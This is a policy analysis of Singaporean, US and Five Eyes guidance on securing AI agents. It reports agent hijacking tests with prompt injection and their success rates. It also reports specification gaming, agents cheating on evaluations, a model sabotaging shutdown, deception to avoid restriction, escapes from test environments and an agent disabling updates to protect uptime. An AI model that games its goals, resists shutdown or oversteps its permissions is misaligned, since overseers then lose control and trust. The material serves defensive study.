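Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, who is also in charge of cybersecurity, announced the draft at Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW). The programme for SICW's *High-Level Panel* (2025) that day, subtitled "Infinite Actions, Finite Control", covered more than hijacking. It described "new and unpredictable risks" and agents that challenge existing assumptions about control, containment and accountability. These assumptions are not only about attackers, and the server's owner in variant (c) also assumed that the agent was under control.

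The consultation ran until 31 December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore sent its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) to David Koh, CSA's chief executive, on 30 December. The comment most relevant to scope came a day later from CrowdStrike, a security company. Its *Request for Comment Response* (2025) strongly supported CSA's decision to address the specific risks of agents in a separate addendum, and particularly praised the focus on capabilities. It described agents as "self‑managing, goal‑driven AI systems" that plan, act and iterate over several steps. On that description, the danger comes partly from the agent's pursuit of a goal, so a focus on capabilities suits agents better than a list of possible attackers does.

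The addendum's purpose hardly changed between the two versions. CSA said in its October announcement, and again in June in nearly the same sentences, that agents bring new risks, with greater potential for impact, because of what they can do and the tools and data they can reach. The final text also keeps the exclusion of AI safety that was already in place in 2024. By June the NCSC and its partners had published their joint guidance, which warned about unpredictable agents, but CSA did not change its scope statement to match its own threat section.

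CSA has also warned the public about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, and variants such as NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, CSA's advisory asks organisations to give each agent a narrow task, keep lasting logs, and require human approval for irreversible actions. It also recommends policy-enforcing proxies, which sit between the agent and its tools and block forbidden commands, and negative testing before deployment, which checks that the agent cannot do what it should not.

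Most of this would help with an agent that misbehaves on its own. A proxy that refuses any change to update settings would stop the server agent, and a negative test would show whether the proxy works. Human approval is less certain to help, because switching off updates is easy to reverse and so might not require it. CSA's recovery advice is written for a compromise, after which the organisation returns to a known good state. These measures count as "covered by shared safeguards".

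### The discussion paper with FAR.AI

*Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper* (CSA and FAR.AI, 2025) appeared on 23 October 2025, the day after the draft addendum, under a very similar title. The collaboration is surprising because FAR.AI is a Californian non-profit that researches AI safety, the subject CSA had just set aside. CSA is a named co-author and presents the paper on its own website, so this was a joint project.

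In the summary, CSA and FAR.AI frame the problem in traditional information security terms rather than in terms of misaligned objectives, even though FAR.AI is a safety organisation. They want security to extend to the new features of agents to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they set out how attackers could exploit those features. Their central concern is that attackers can turn an agent's autonomy against its owner. On this framing, an agent whose autonomy is itself the problem is "covered by effect" at most.

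CSA and FAR.AI do argue in the paper that conventional controls are "necessary but not sufficient" for agents, which matters for model-initiated misbehaviour. They also identify open problems that need more investment, and they treat security as a responsibility shared by developers, vendors, companies, users, regulators and researchers. Shared responsibility fits the case of the server agent, which had a chain of firms behind it.

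It is hard to tell from the paper's framing how it influenced the addendum. Although it is a joint paper with a safety organisation, it is mainly about attackers, which matches CSA's scope statement and the ScamSeer scores. T7, the part of the addendum that goes furthest towards AI safety, comes from OWASP, an industry security project. It is the clearest statement about misaligned agents in CSA's advice.

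### IMDA's framework for organisations that deploy agents

IMDA focused on the governance of agents, meaning the rules and responsibilities inside an organisation. It published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and a revised version, 1.5, in May. The framework is voluntary and intended for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build, buy or rent them, including small firms that rent a ready-made server agent.

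The framework lists five kinds of harm that agents can do:

- erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date
- unauthorised actions, which go beyond what the organisation permits
- biased or unfair actions
- data breaches
- disruption to connected systems, as when an agent deletes code that is in use

None of these requires an attacker, and erroneous actions would rarely involve one. The framework fits the label "named in scope" more clearly than anything CSA has published, because no scope statement conflicts with its list.

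It fits variant (b), the misread instruction, which is an erroneous action, but it fits variant (c) less well. The action in (c) was not erroneous by the agent's own measure, since uptime rose. It was not clearly unauthorised either, since the agent had permission to change the settings and nobody had told it to leave updates alone. A written company policy that servers must install updates would make the case clear. The US definition of a control incident has the opposite weakness.

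IMDA advises organisations to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip the agent's users to act responsibly. For accountability, it wants organisations to choose checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next step, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also wants them to audit this human oversight regularly. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may well start approving requests without reading them.

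IMDA wants organisations to test, before deployment, how accurately an agent carries out a whole task and whether it keeps to policy. The server agent, for example, would do very well on a test of uptime alone, but checking it against an update policy would reveal the fault. Computer Weekly reports that IMDA is preparing more detailed guidelines for testing agents, based on its existing starter kit for applications that use language models. IMDA calls the framework a "living document" and has asked companies for case studies.

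Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes the framework's extension to agents that control devices. IMDA tells organisations to judge each use by the data and outside systems the agent can reach, its level of autonomy and the complexity of its task. They should give the agent the fewest permissions it needs, set standard procedures, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it after launch. They should also have a way to take it offline when it malfunctions. The word "malfunction" is significant because a machine can malfunction without an attacker. Blockport also reports that speakers at a summit in Singapore, including Ya-Qin Zhang, discussed software errors with physical consequences. A test based on effects on computers would miss, for instance, an agent driving a warehouse robot into a worker while every computer kept running normally.

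### Laws, institutions and Singapore's stance on safety

CSA belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, and Teo's ministry manages it. Its main statute, the Cybersecurity Act 2018, defines cybersecurity as a state in which a computer is protected from unauthorised access or attack, so that it stays available and its information stays intact and confidential. An incident under the Act is an activity "without lawful authority" that harms a computer's cybersecurity. The server agent had its owner's permission to change the settings, so variant (c) would probably not be an incident. CSA's scope statement stays close to the Act's definition, but its account of rogue actions goes beyond it. The agency is free to do that in voluntary advice, because the definition limits legal duties, such as the duty of critical infrastructure owners to report incidents, and not what CSA may warn people about.

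IMDA is a statutory board with its own 2016 Act, and it answers to the same ministry as CSA. It has no general power to license AI agents or to punish a company whose agent misbehaves. Its agentic framework continues a series of voluntary AI frameworks that began in 2019. In practice, CSA advises on protecting the system, while IMDA advises on running it responsibly. Since one minister oversees both, a gap between their documents should be easier to close than one between rival departments.

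Singapore's AI Safety Institute researches how to test models and make them safer, and it works with similar institutes abroad. The government gave this role in 2024 to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, so the institute has no statute of its own and no powers over companies. When the institutes tested agents together in 2025, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the British institute led on cyber security. Such leaks can happen while an agent is doing an ordinary task for an ordinary user, with no attacker present.

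The government has openly supported AI safety research. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 participants that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after deployment through monitoring and intervention. Control research deals with the kind of agent that CSA's T7 describes. When CSA wrote six months later that it did not specifically address AI safety, it was leaving out a subject that its government was promoting and that IMDA and the institute were already handling.

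## United States, January 2025 to May 2026: from hijacked agents to uncompromised models

On 8 January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) brought agents that misbehave without an attacker into US security policy, through one clause of a federal notice asking the public for advice on securing AI agents. A year earlier, the same office, under another name, had tested agents only against attackers. Alongside hijacking and backdoors, the notice listed the risk from "uncompromised models", meaning models that nobody has tampered with. Singapore's CSA had already made a similar point with its idea of rogue actions, but CAISI explicitly listed "specification gaming" and "misaligned objectives" among the risks. The notice covers such behaviour only when it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

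### The hijacking tests of January 2025

The office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, described its tests in a technical blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles things like email, travel bookings and bank payments. Each test gives the agent an ordinary task and hides an instruction in something it has to read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

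The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The staff also gave the imaginary attacker more serious goals, such as making the agent run a malicious program or send out a user's files in bulk.

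The jump from 11% to 81% is a good reason to distrust a good score against old attacks. But the testers measured whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction, so an agent that switched off its server's updates on its own to protect its uptime figure would have passed.

### A new name and a different list of dangers

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour. It also made CAISI the industry's main contact in government. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), by ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards, describes this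 role as facilitating testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems.

Each of these dangers involves a hostile person or state. Within ten days of Britain renaming its institute, Peter Kyle added that risks may also come from the models themselves, but Lutnick's statement included no similar point.

NIST dropped misalignment from its guidance under President Biden, almost a year before the renaming. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, traced the history in its reply to CAISI's request. NIST's April 2024 draft of a risk profile for generative AI listed misaligned or badly specified goals, along with deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final version, from July 2024, left these out and kept only human reactions to AI, such as over-reliance and emotional attachment. The renamed centre put misaligned objectives back into a NIST document seven months after Lutnick's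 statement.

### The clause and its surroundings

CAISI published its request in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and took comments until 9 March 2026. In the background passage, NIST sets aside the weaknesses that agents share with all software and concentrates on risks that come from the model inside the agent:

- attacks through what a model reads or learns from, such as indirect prompt injection and data poisoning
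- backdoors that someone has deliberately placed in a model
- uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten one of the three security properties, for example because they game a specification or pursue a misaligned objective

A few days later, CAISI said explicitly in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that uncompromised models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

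Little else in the notice supports the clause. The summary at the top, which is all many readers will see, mentions hijacking, backdoor attacks and "other exploits". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, began its report by describing the request as an effort to address exploitation threats. The only staff research CAISI mentions is on hijacking.

The 24 questions that follow are grouped under five headings, and none of the questions mentions specification gaming or misaligned objectives. CAISI's example of a control inside the model is robustness to prompt injection. A company that went straight to the questions could have answered all 24 without considering an agent that goes wrong by itself.

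This is weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears, because the questions don't mention data poisoning or backdoors either. CAISI asks throughout about "security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities", which is broad enough to cover everything in the background passage. One question fits misaligned agents particularly well, because it is about how far developers have got with ways to undo "unwanted actions", and an agent can take those without an attacker's involvement. It was one of nine questions that CAISI asked respondents to prioritize if they were short of time.

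The request leaves out the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. An agent that breaks into a third party's network while doing legitimate work falls under the clause on uncompromised models, because the break-in compromises the integrity of the third party's system. Some agents did this during the British institute's tests in July 2026.

### What passes CAISI's test and what fails it

An example from Anthropic passes the test. A user tells an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only last month's emails from that person. The agent deletes all of last month's emails and every email the person ever sent. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has permission to delete emails. But information the user wanted is gone, which is a loss of integrity and availability.

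*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a roundup of the replies for the Technology Policy Institute, mentions a scenario from the contract-software company Docusign, a "$1M renewal without a checkpoint". If an agent managing a firm's contracts renewed one for a million dollars without human review, the firm would lose a great deal of money. But the records would be accurate, nothing would have leaked, and every system would be running. The scenario therefore fails the test, because integrity, confidentiality and availability are all unharmed.

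Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to the personnel system but uses budget documents, offer letters and public information to work out what employees earn. The company argues that this does not technically breach confidentiality, because the agent was allowed to read every document. One could reply that the employer, by closing the personnel system to the agent, restricted access to salaries and not just to one database. The answer depends on what the employer meant to protect, which most employers will never have written down.

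The server agent in variant (c), reboot avoidance, meets CAISI's test more easily than it meets the first half of the legal definition of an incident, which covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise a property. CAISI requires only that the behaviour "may" pose a threat, and a server with its known weaknesses left open is plainly under threat even if no one exploits them for a year. The clause names a cause but also requires this possible threat, so it counts as "covered by effect".

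Without the condition, the security request would have covered every mistake an agent can make, however trivial, and the replies would have been of little use to people who secure computers. But no law required CAISI to impose this condition. The statute it cites as authority for the request supports best practices for AI systems "including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks", so CAISI could have asked about safety as well.

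### Agents that cheat in CAISI's tests

CAISI had encountered model-initiated misbehaviour in its own field and discussed it in a research blog post, *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), the comment from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, cites that work and lists the known patterns. Models search for the test's answers, disable the infrastructure it runs on, or exploit accidental features of its implementation.

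All of this is specification gaming. If a coding agent finds the official fix online and copies it, it has learned nothing about the bug, and an evaluator who trusts the result will overrate the agent. Mallah says that results are not valid unless the evaluators controlled for cheating.

Only some of these patterns meet CAISI's own condition. Knocking out a test server meets it because availability is lost, but looking up an answer on the open web does not, because no data or system is damaged. The model is doing much the same thing in both cases, taking whatever route leads to the score, so a centre that studied only cases that meet the condition would miss most of this behaviour.

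The cheating work is good evidence that CAISI's staff regard model-initiated misbehaviour as part of their job. It is weaker evidence about the centre's security advice, because the immediate harm from a cheating agent is a bad measurement, which affects the evaluator. A server owner could reasonably read about it and think it somebody else's problem. Outsiders will also find it hard to track how common the cheating is. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how particular AI systems perform.

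### Replies that took up the clause

Wallsten and Lam count more than 80 substantive replies. Mallah's goes furthest on misaligned agents, which he calls a "synthetic insider threat". An employee who turns against a firm is dangerous because they already have access, and Mallah thinks a misaligned agent would be worse in several respects. Its access is legitimate, so defences at the edge of the network would not stop it. It has no colleagues who might notice a change of mood. It can collect data and credentials through small steps that are each permitted. An agent that understands an organisation well enough to be useful could also understand how the organisation monitors it.

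Mallah concludes that ordinary security testing will miss such an agent, since testers look for forbidden actions and the agent need not take any. He wants evaluators to watch agents covertly, for long periods and under realistic conditions. Warning signs would include gathering more data than the task requires, shaping what overseers see, trying to leave something behind that would survive a shutdown, and deliberately performing worse when the agent suspects a test.

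For evidence, Mallah cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. These show that a model can resist being switched off without an attacker's help, but they don't show an agent patiently gathering influence inside a company, the scenario the insider comparison brings to mind. Mallah says only that agents could "in principle" stay below the threshold of detection. The server agent is a much more mundane case, since it takes one permitted step for an obvious reason and does not try to hide it. Mallah's more ordinary recommendations would deal with it: granting permissions one action at a time, letting them expire, and keeping a full log of the agent's plans as well as its actions.

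Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) write mostly about hijacking in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, the reply from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But they recommend that people read an agent's visible reasoning and review its work at regular intervals, because both can reveal misalignment as well as compromise. They also ask CAISI to study "cyberautonomy", the point at which an agent could keep itself running, pay for its own hosting and evade shutdown without any human behind it.

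Their best material on harm without attackers is about groups of agents. They cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. Only two of the 15 models managed it sustainably. Nobody had hijacked the other 13, and probably none had a misaligned objective in the usual sense. They failed to account for how their catch would affect the group. The experiment gives a reason to worry about uncompromised models, but it falls outside CAISI's condition because depleting a shared resource doesn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability.

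Hayum and colleagues also observe that it can be hard to tell whether an agent is compromised at all, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, with no line of code that an investigator can point to. They do not apply this to the clause, but it makes the clause harder to use, because CAISI sorts its risks by whether the agent is compromised. The owner of the server would have to rule out a planted email and a backdoor before calling the model uncompromised, which may take a long investigation or never be possible. This counts in favour of controls that work whatever the cause.

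### Anthropic's case for a missing category

Anthropic made the most careful argument, which was mainly about gaps in NIST's documents. It says NIST's texts on AI security cover outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse one, but not a properly working agent that stays within its permissions and still does harm. According to Anthropic, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning leaves out failures caused by design flaws, its guidance on misuse leaves out accidents, and its guidance on secure development stops before deployment. Anthropic adds that NIST's guide to incident response gives seven examples of an incident, all of which begin with "an attacker".

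The company accepts that each of these choices was reasonable but objects that together they leave out what it calls the central case for agents. It also doubts that the statutory definition of an incident could cover that case, because the definition requires harm "without lawful authority", and an agent that uses the calendar its user gave it access to arguably has that authority.

Anthropic overstates this a little. It quotes only the first half of the definition, and the second half also counts a breach of policy as an incident. The salary case would therefore be an incident at a firm whose policy forbids AI agents to infer salaries. NIST's 2012 general guide to risk assessment also counts errors and structural failures as threats, so some of the vocabulary already existed. But Anthropic's point still holds for national statistics and for comparing agents, because a definition that works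 only for firms with the right policy is a poor basis for either.

It asked NIST for shared terms for these failures, so that developers and owners can describe them in the same way and researchers can start to measure them. It did not want a fixed test, because whether an action was a failure often depends on what the user intended. According to Wallsten and Lam, Microsoft also told NIST that the existing incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

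### Replies that put hijacking first

Opposition to the clause was mostly a matter of emphasis. Wallsten and Lam report a consensus among respondents that prompt injection is the top threat, and none of the ten main points they draw from the replies is directly about misaligned objectives. The closest is Anthropic and Microsoft's request for new incident definitions.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) shows how a discussion of agents that misbehave without an attacker could turn into one about attacks. The forum, a non-profit supported by the large AI developers, including Anthropic, lists "rogue action" first among its four concerns. It defines this as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, which would cover the server agent in all three variants. The next sentence calls prompt injection a core driver of the risk, and the rest of the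 paragraph is about prompt injection. The forum's research suggestions include better resistance to injection and better reliability, but none address agents that game their goals. CSA made the same shift in its ScamSeer example, where a row on unintended actions was about malicious tools.

The forum had a reasonable case for focusing on prompt injection, a known weakness that has no cure and that anyone can exploit today. Wallsten and Lam report that two think tanks cited attacks which get past the models' defences more than 90% of the time. A security team with a limited budget could sensibly start with prompt injection, but that is no reason to leave out the risk of agents misbehaving without an attacker.

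Some replies would have narrowed the subject in a more lasting way. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted to update a 2014 federal policy that assures companies they can share technical information about cyber threats without much fear of antitrust law. It proposed widening the policy's definition of threat information to include the AI-specific weaknesses in the request. Its examples were prompt-injection patterns and signs of poisoned training data, both of which come from attackers. Developers who wanted to share information about how their agents game uptime targets would be covered only if "vulnerabilities" were read broadly enough to include that behavior.

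Trade associations cared more about how binding any guidance would be than about what it said. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, another industry group, asked for practical guidance, real-world testing and consistency with existing frameworks. The software association BSA did list autonomous behaviour with real-world consequences among the threats unique to agents.

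Voluntary guidance may become binding in practice. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it. If they are right and a future standard covers uncompromised models, an owner whose agent switched off updates before an intruder got in could no longer argue that nobody had foreseen the risk.

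### NIST's summary of the replies

In May 2026, NIST published its own digest of the responses as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to help with implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards.

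The abstract mentions "novel security threats" without separating attacks from misaligned objectives. This supports few conclusions, because abstracts are short and CAISI's own summary of its request left out uncompromised models, which the request included a few paragraphs later. The general finding that old principles need adapting is compatible with either view of the clause, since firms that fear only hijacking and firms that fear their own agents can both agree with it. But an official who read only the abstract would not learn that anyone had raised the question of uncompromised models.

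### Who is responsible for what

CAISI works under NIST's legal powers. The request cites one provision on AI research and best practices and another on NIST's general functions, which include helping industry improve product quality. Neither lets NIST order a private company to do anything. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and its guidelines are voluntary.

Under federal information-security law, CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, so it could require them to keep AI agents away from update settings. It can only give private firms advice and warnings. CISA's part of the U.S. Code defines an incident more narrowly than the definition NIST uses. It covers harm done without lawful authority to information or information systems, but not violations of policy. The server agent acted with its owner's permission, so CISA has a weaker legal basis than NIST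 for treating the case as an incident.

NSA's defensive role comes from a 1990 presidential directive that made its director responsible for securing national security systems, such as those that carry classified information or control weapons. NSA acts as an adviser to everyone else. Its centre for AI security, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, publishes advice jointly with other agencies.

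On paper, NIST handles standards and measurement, CISA looks after civilian networks, and NSA looks after secret ones. None of them has the job of watching for misaligned agents in ordinary companies. The White House came closest to assigning it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by NIST and CAISI staff, quotes the plan's aim of limiting the damage to critical services "if systems fail", which can happen without an attacker. The plan gave NIST, including CAISI, the lead in working AI into standards and response frameworks.

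The working definition that Nelson presented on the day of those slides, 14 May 2026, is narrower and covers AI only as a victim or target. Nelson also described AI that deceives, but on someone's behalf, such as a phisher or a defender who sets a trap for intruders. In the same month, CISA and NSA signed the five countries' joint guidance on agents, which took a broader view.

### Standards, identities and overlays

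CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, while the request was still open. The initiative promotes industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. These aims do not repeat or contradict the clause on uncompromised models, and later work has dealt mostly with identity.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes which agent is acting, and authorisation determines what it may do. In the server example, giving the agent its own identity would make its change easy to trace, since the log would show the agent's name instead of the administrator's, but it would not prevent the change. In variant (c), the right agent makes the request with the right credentials, and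 every check succeeds. Only a narrower authorisation, which the owner must think to set beforehand, would stop the request.

NIST's control overlays may do more for such an owner. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the agency's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list agents among the overlays' subjects, along with language models, prediction and classification. The catalogue is meant to address errors and failures as well as attacks, and several of its standard controls fit the server closely. Least privilege would deny the agent any permission it doesn't need. Restrictions on changes would keep it out of the system's settings. A control on fixing flaws requires organisations to install security updates within a set time, so an agent that switched them off would break a written rule.

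An overlay for agents therefore starts out as "covered by shared safeguards" almost automatically. To go further, it would have to include misaligned objectives among the reasons for choosing a control. The reasons affect which controls are chosen, because someone thinking only of hijacking might relax the restrictions on an agent that reads nothing from outsiders, even though that agent can still game its uptime figure.

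### The clause returns under another name

CAISI, by then renamed again, published the strongest American text with NSA and CISA in October 2026. It sets out practices for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that no one instructed it to take. By then, events had forced the agencies to address the subject. Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported models escaping from test environments over the summer and hacking real organisations.

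The definition drops CAISI's January condition, so a control incident need not be a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA also accept that the rule an agent breaks may be "explicit or implicit". This is close to the vocabulary Anthropic asked for in March. The salary case fits the definition because closing the personnel system implies a rule about salaries. The million-dollar renewal, which failed CAISI's earlier test, probably fits too if the firm expected a person to approve large commitments.

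The deleted emails are a doubtful case under the October text. They qualified in January because information was lost. In October the agencies ask whether anyone directed the action, and the user did tell the agent to delete emails, in words that arguably meant what the agent took them to mean. The October text is therefore wider than the clause for agents that exceed their limits, but perhaps narrower for agents that misunderstand instructions. It still counts as "named in scope", which the request did not.

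The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If the server agent tries to turn off the updates and a permission blocks it, the attempt is worth recording, and the owner learns what the agent would do with more freedom. Under the practices, organisations should give agents clear limits and assume that the agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Johnson notes the practices' warning against relying solely on other AI systems to restrain an agent, a warning Mallah had also given. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, had told Congress that month that leading developers were relying almost entirely on such systems.

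Later publications again concern people who use AI for their own ends. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that CAISI put out for comment on 24 November, covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA's guidance at the start of December is for organisations facing AI-fuelled attacks. Neither document withdraws the October definition, but that definition is in a voluntary document written mainly for organisations that train and test the most capable agents. The natural place to bring it to everyone else would be the general guidelines on agent security, for which CAISI collected its 80-odd replies.

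## Five countries' joint guidance, May to August 2026

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which runs Australia's cyber security centre, wrote it with CISA, NSA, the NCSC and the Canadian and New Zealand centres. The agencies cover harm from an agent's own behaviour and, unlike CAISI in January, do not require that behaviour to threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. But much of their practical advice still assumes an attacker. In August, an AI assistant tampered with a gym's bookings, which exposed further weaknesses in that advice.

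### Scope and audience

The agencies write that they consider threats to agents and vulnerabilities within them, "as well as risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". That clearly counts as "named in scope". Several later passages of the joint guidance are narrower than this scope statement, whereas in Singapore, CSA's scope statement was narrower than its list of threats.

The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The agencies advise all of them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent, and ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* leads with that suggestion. The agencies open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations already use them for more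 than low-risk tasks.

The agencies' description of an agent also allows for misaligned objectives. They distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems partly by their ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives", goals that the owner has not fully spelled out. Their example of a measurable goal is "minimise downtime for this server". A few pages later, an agent given almost the same goal switches off security updates, so the misbehaviour follows from an instruction that the agencies regard as ordinary.

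### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a short scenario.

| Risk group | What happens in the scenario | What starts the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent with broad access changes contracts and approves payments | An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on out-of-date permissions and exposes accounts, billing and refunds | An attacker takes over a scheduling component |
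| Behaviour | An agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs | A malicious insider asks it to |
| Structural | Several agents overload their system and pass invented results to one another | The software that hands work between them has a flaw |
| Accountability | Several agents together produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can trace the cause | An error occurs somewhere in the chain |

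The scenarios that begin without an attacker are in the structural and accountability groups. In the structural scenario, the agents begin to fail on their own before a malicious or badly configured tool appears. The accountability scenario has no attacker.

The scenario is an odd choice to illustrate behaviour risks. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch to every device and "clean up the firewall logs" along the way. The agent obeys because its permissions allow it, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. Its mistake is to obey the wrong person, which the agencies discuss under privilege as the "confused deputy" pattern. It has no misaligned objective and finds no shortcut. Readers who look only at the highlighted scenarios would conclude that behaviour risks come from dishonest colleagues. The server example gets a single sentence in the text below the scenario.

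In the structural group, the agencies use "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has compromised. Such an agent can spread false information to others, exploit their trust and alter logs. The causes they list include stolen credentials, tampering with suppliers' software and poisoned environments. CSA's term "rogue actions" is broader. Someone who searches the joint guidance for "rogue" to learn about misaligned agents will find only a passage about attackers.

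### What the behaviour group covers

The text on behaviour covers agents that misbehave on their own much more fully than the scenario does. It has four parts, and only the last requires an attacker.

**Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour.** The agencies describe three ways for an agent to go wrong. It may find a loophole, which they call specification gaming and illustrate with the server example. It may over-optimise, pushing a reasonable goal to an unsafe extreme because nobody has enforced a limit. The server agent, for instance, might go on to suspend backups and virus scans because each slows the machine a little. Or it may misinterpret an ambiguous instruction, as in variant (b). The agencies count loopholes that go against the goal's intention "or create security vulnerabilities", so a loophole that leaves every system secure still counts if it goes against that intention.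 The million-dollar contract renewal that failed CAISI's test would fit this category if the agent had exploited a gap in its instructions.

**Deceptive behaviour.** The agencies first describe actions that people "would interpret as" sycophantic or deceptive. Because developers optimise agents to do well on important tests, an agent may learn to behave better when it appears to be under evaluation, even if it is not. The agencies then make the stronger claim that some AI systems have shown strategic deception. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down or restricted, or hide a vulnerability that it has found. The agencies cite no source for these claims and do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs, so an owner cannot judge how much effort to spend on it. In one good example from the British institute's tests in July, an agent edited its earlier activity after someone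 challenged it.

**Emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour.** An agent may have abilities its designers did not plan, or combine its tools in an unexpected order. Groups of agents may become unstable together. The agencies conclude that an organisation cannot fully assess the security risks before deployment. Their advice to start small is based more on this conclusion than on what they write about attackers.

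**Malicious exploitation.** This part covers prompt injection, poisoned training data and similar attacks. It also describes a compromised agent as an insider threat, because its legitimate access lets it steal data while appearing to work normally. Mallah had used almost the same phrase in March for a misaligned agent with no attacker behind it.

Grouping attacks and misalignment together is useful for investigators, because someone who finds a server with its updates turned off learns the cause later, if at all. But the grouping helps little in choosing a remedy, because remedies differ by cause and the agencies list them in a separate chapter.

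### Which controls work against which cause

The agencies group their controls by stage, from design to operation. Grouping them by cause instead shows how much of the advice would help the server's owner in variant (c), reboot avoidance.

| Control | Mainly aimed at | Effect on the server agent in variant (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for prompt injection | Attackers | None, because no outsider sends it anything |
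| Cryptographic proof that the agent runs unmodified code | Attackers | None, because the code is genuine |
| Tests for specification gaming | The model's own behaviour | Could expose the shortcut before release |
| Comparing the agent's active goals with an approved baseline | The model's own behaviour | Probably none, because its goal is still uptime |
| Stopping and asking a person when uncertain | The model's own behaviour | None if the agent is confident |
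| Returning to an earlier version when the agent becomes unpredictable | The model's own behaviour | Little if the earlier version has the same target |
| Least privilege | Any cause | Prevents the change |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Any cause | Prevents the change if the owner rates it as high-impact |

The controls against attackers are mostly familiar controls adapted to agents. Agents should prove their identity before each privileged call, sign their commands and use only components from a trusted register. As with NIST's work on agent identity, an agent that misbehaves without an attacker passes all these checks.

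Testing for specification gaming deals with the cause more directly than the other controls aimed at the model's own behaviour. The agencies recommend reward modelling, in which developers train a second model to score an agent's behaviour, and want the score to cover security as well as performance. A server agent trained this way would lose points for missing updates as well as for downtime. Only developers can change how a model learns. The agencies direct this advice to developers and vendors, and suggest that operators consult it when choosing a product. An operator who rents an agent can ask the vendor whether it ran such tests, but may be unable to check the answer.

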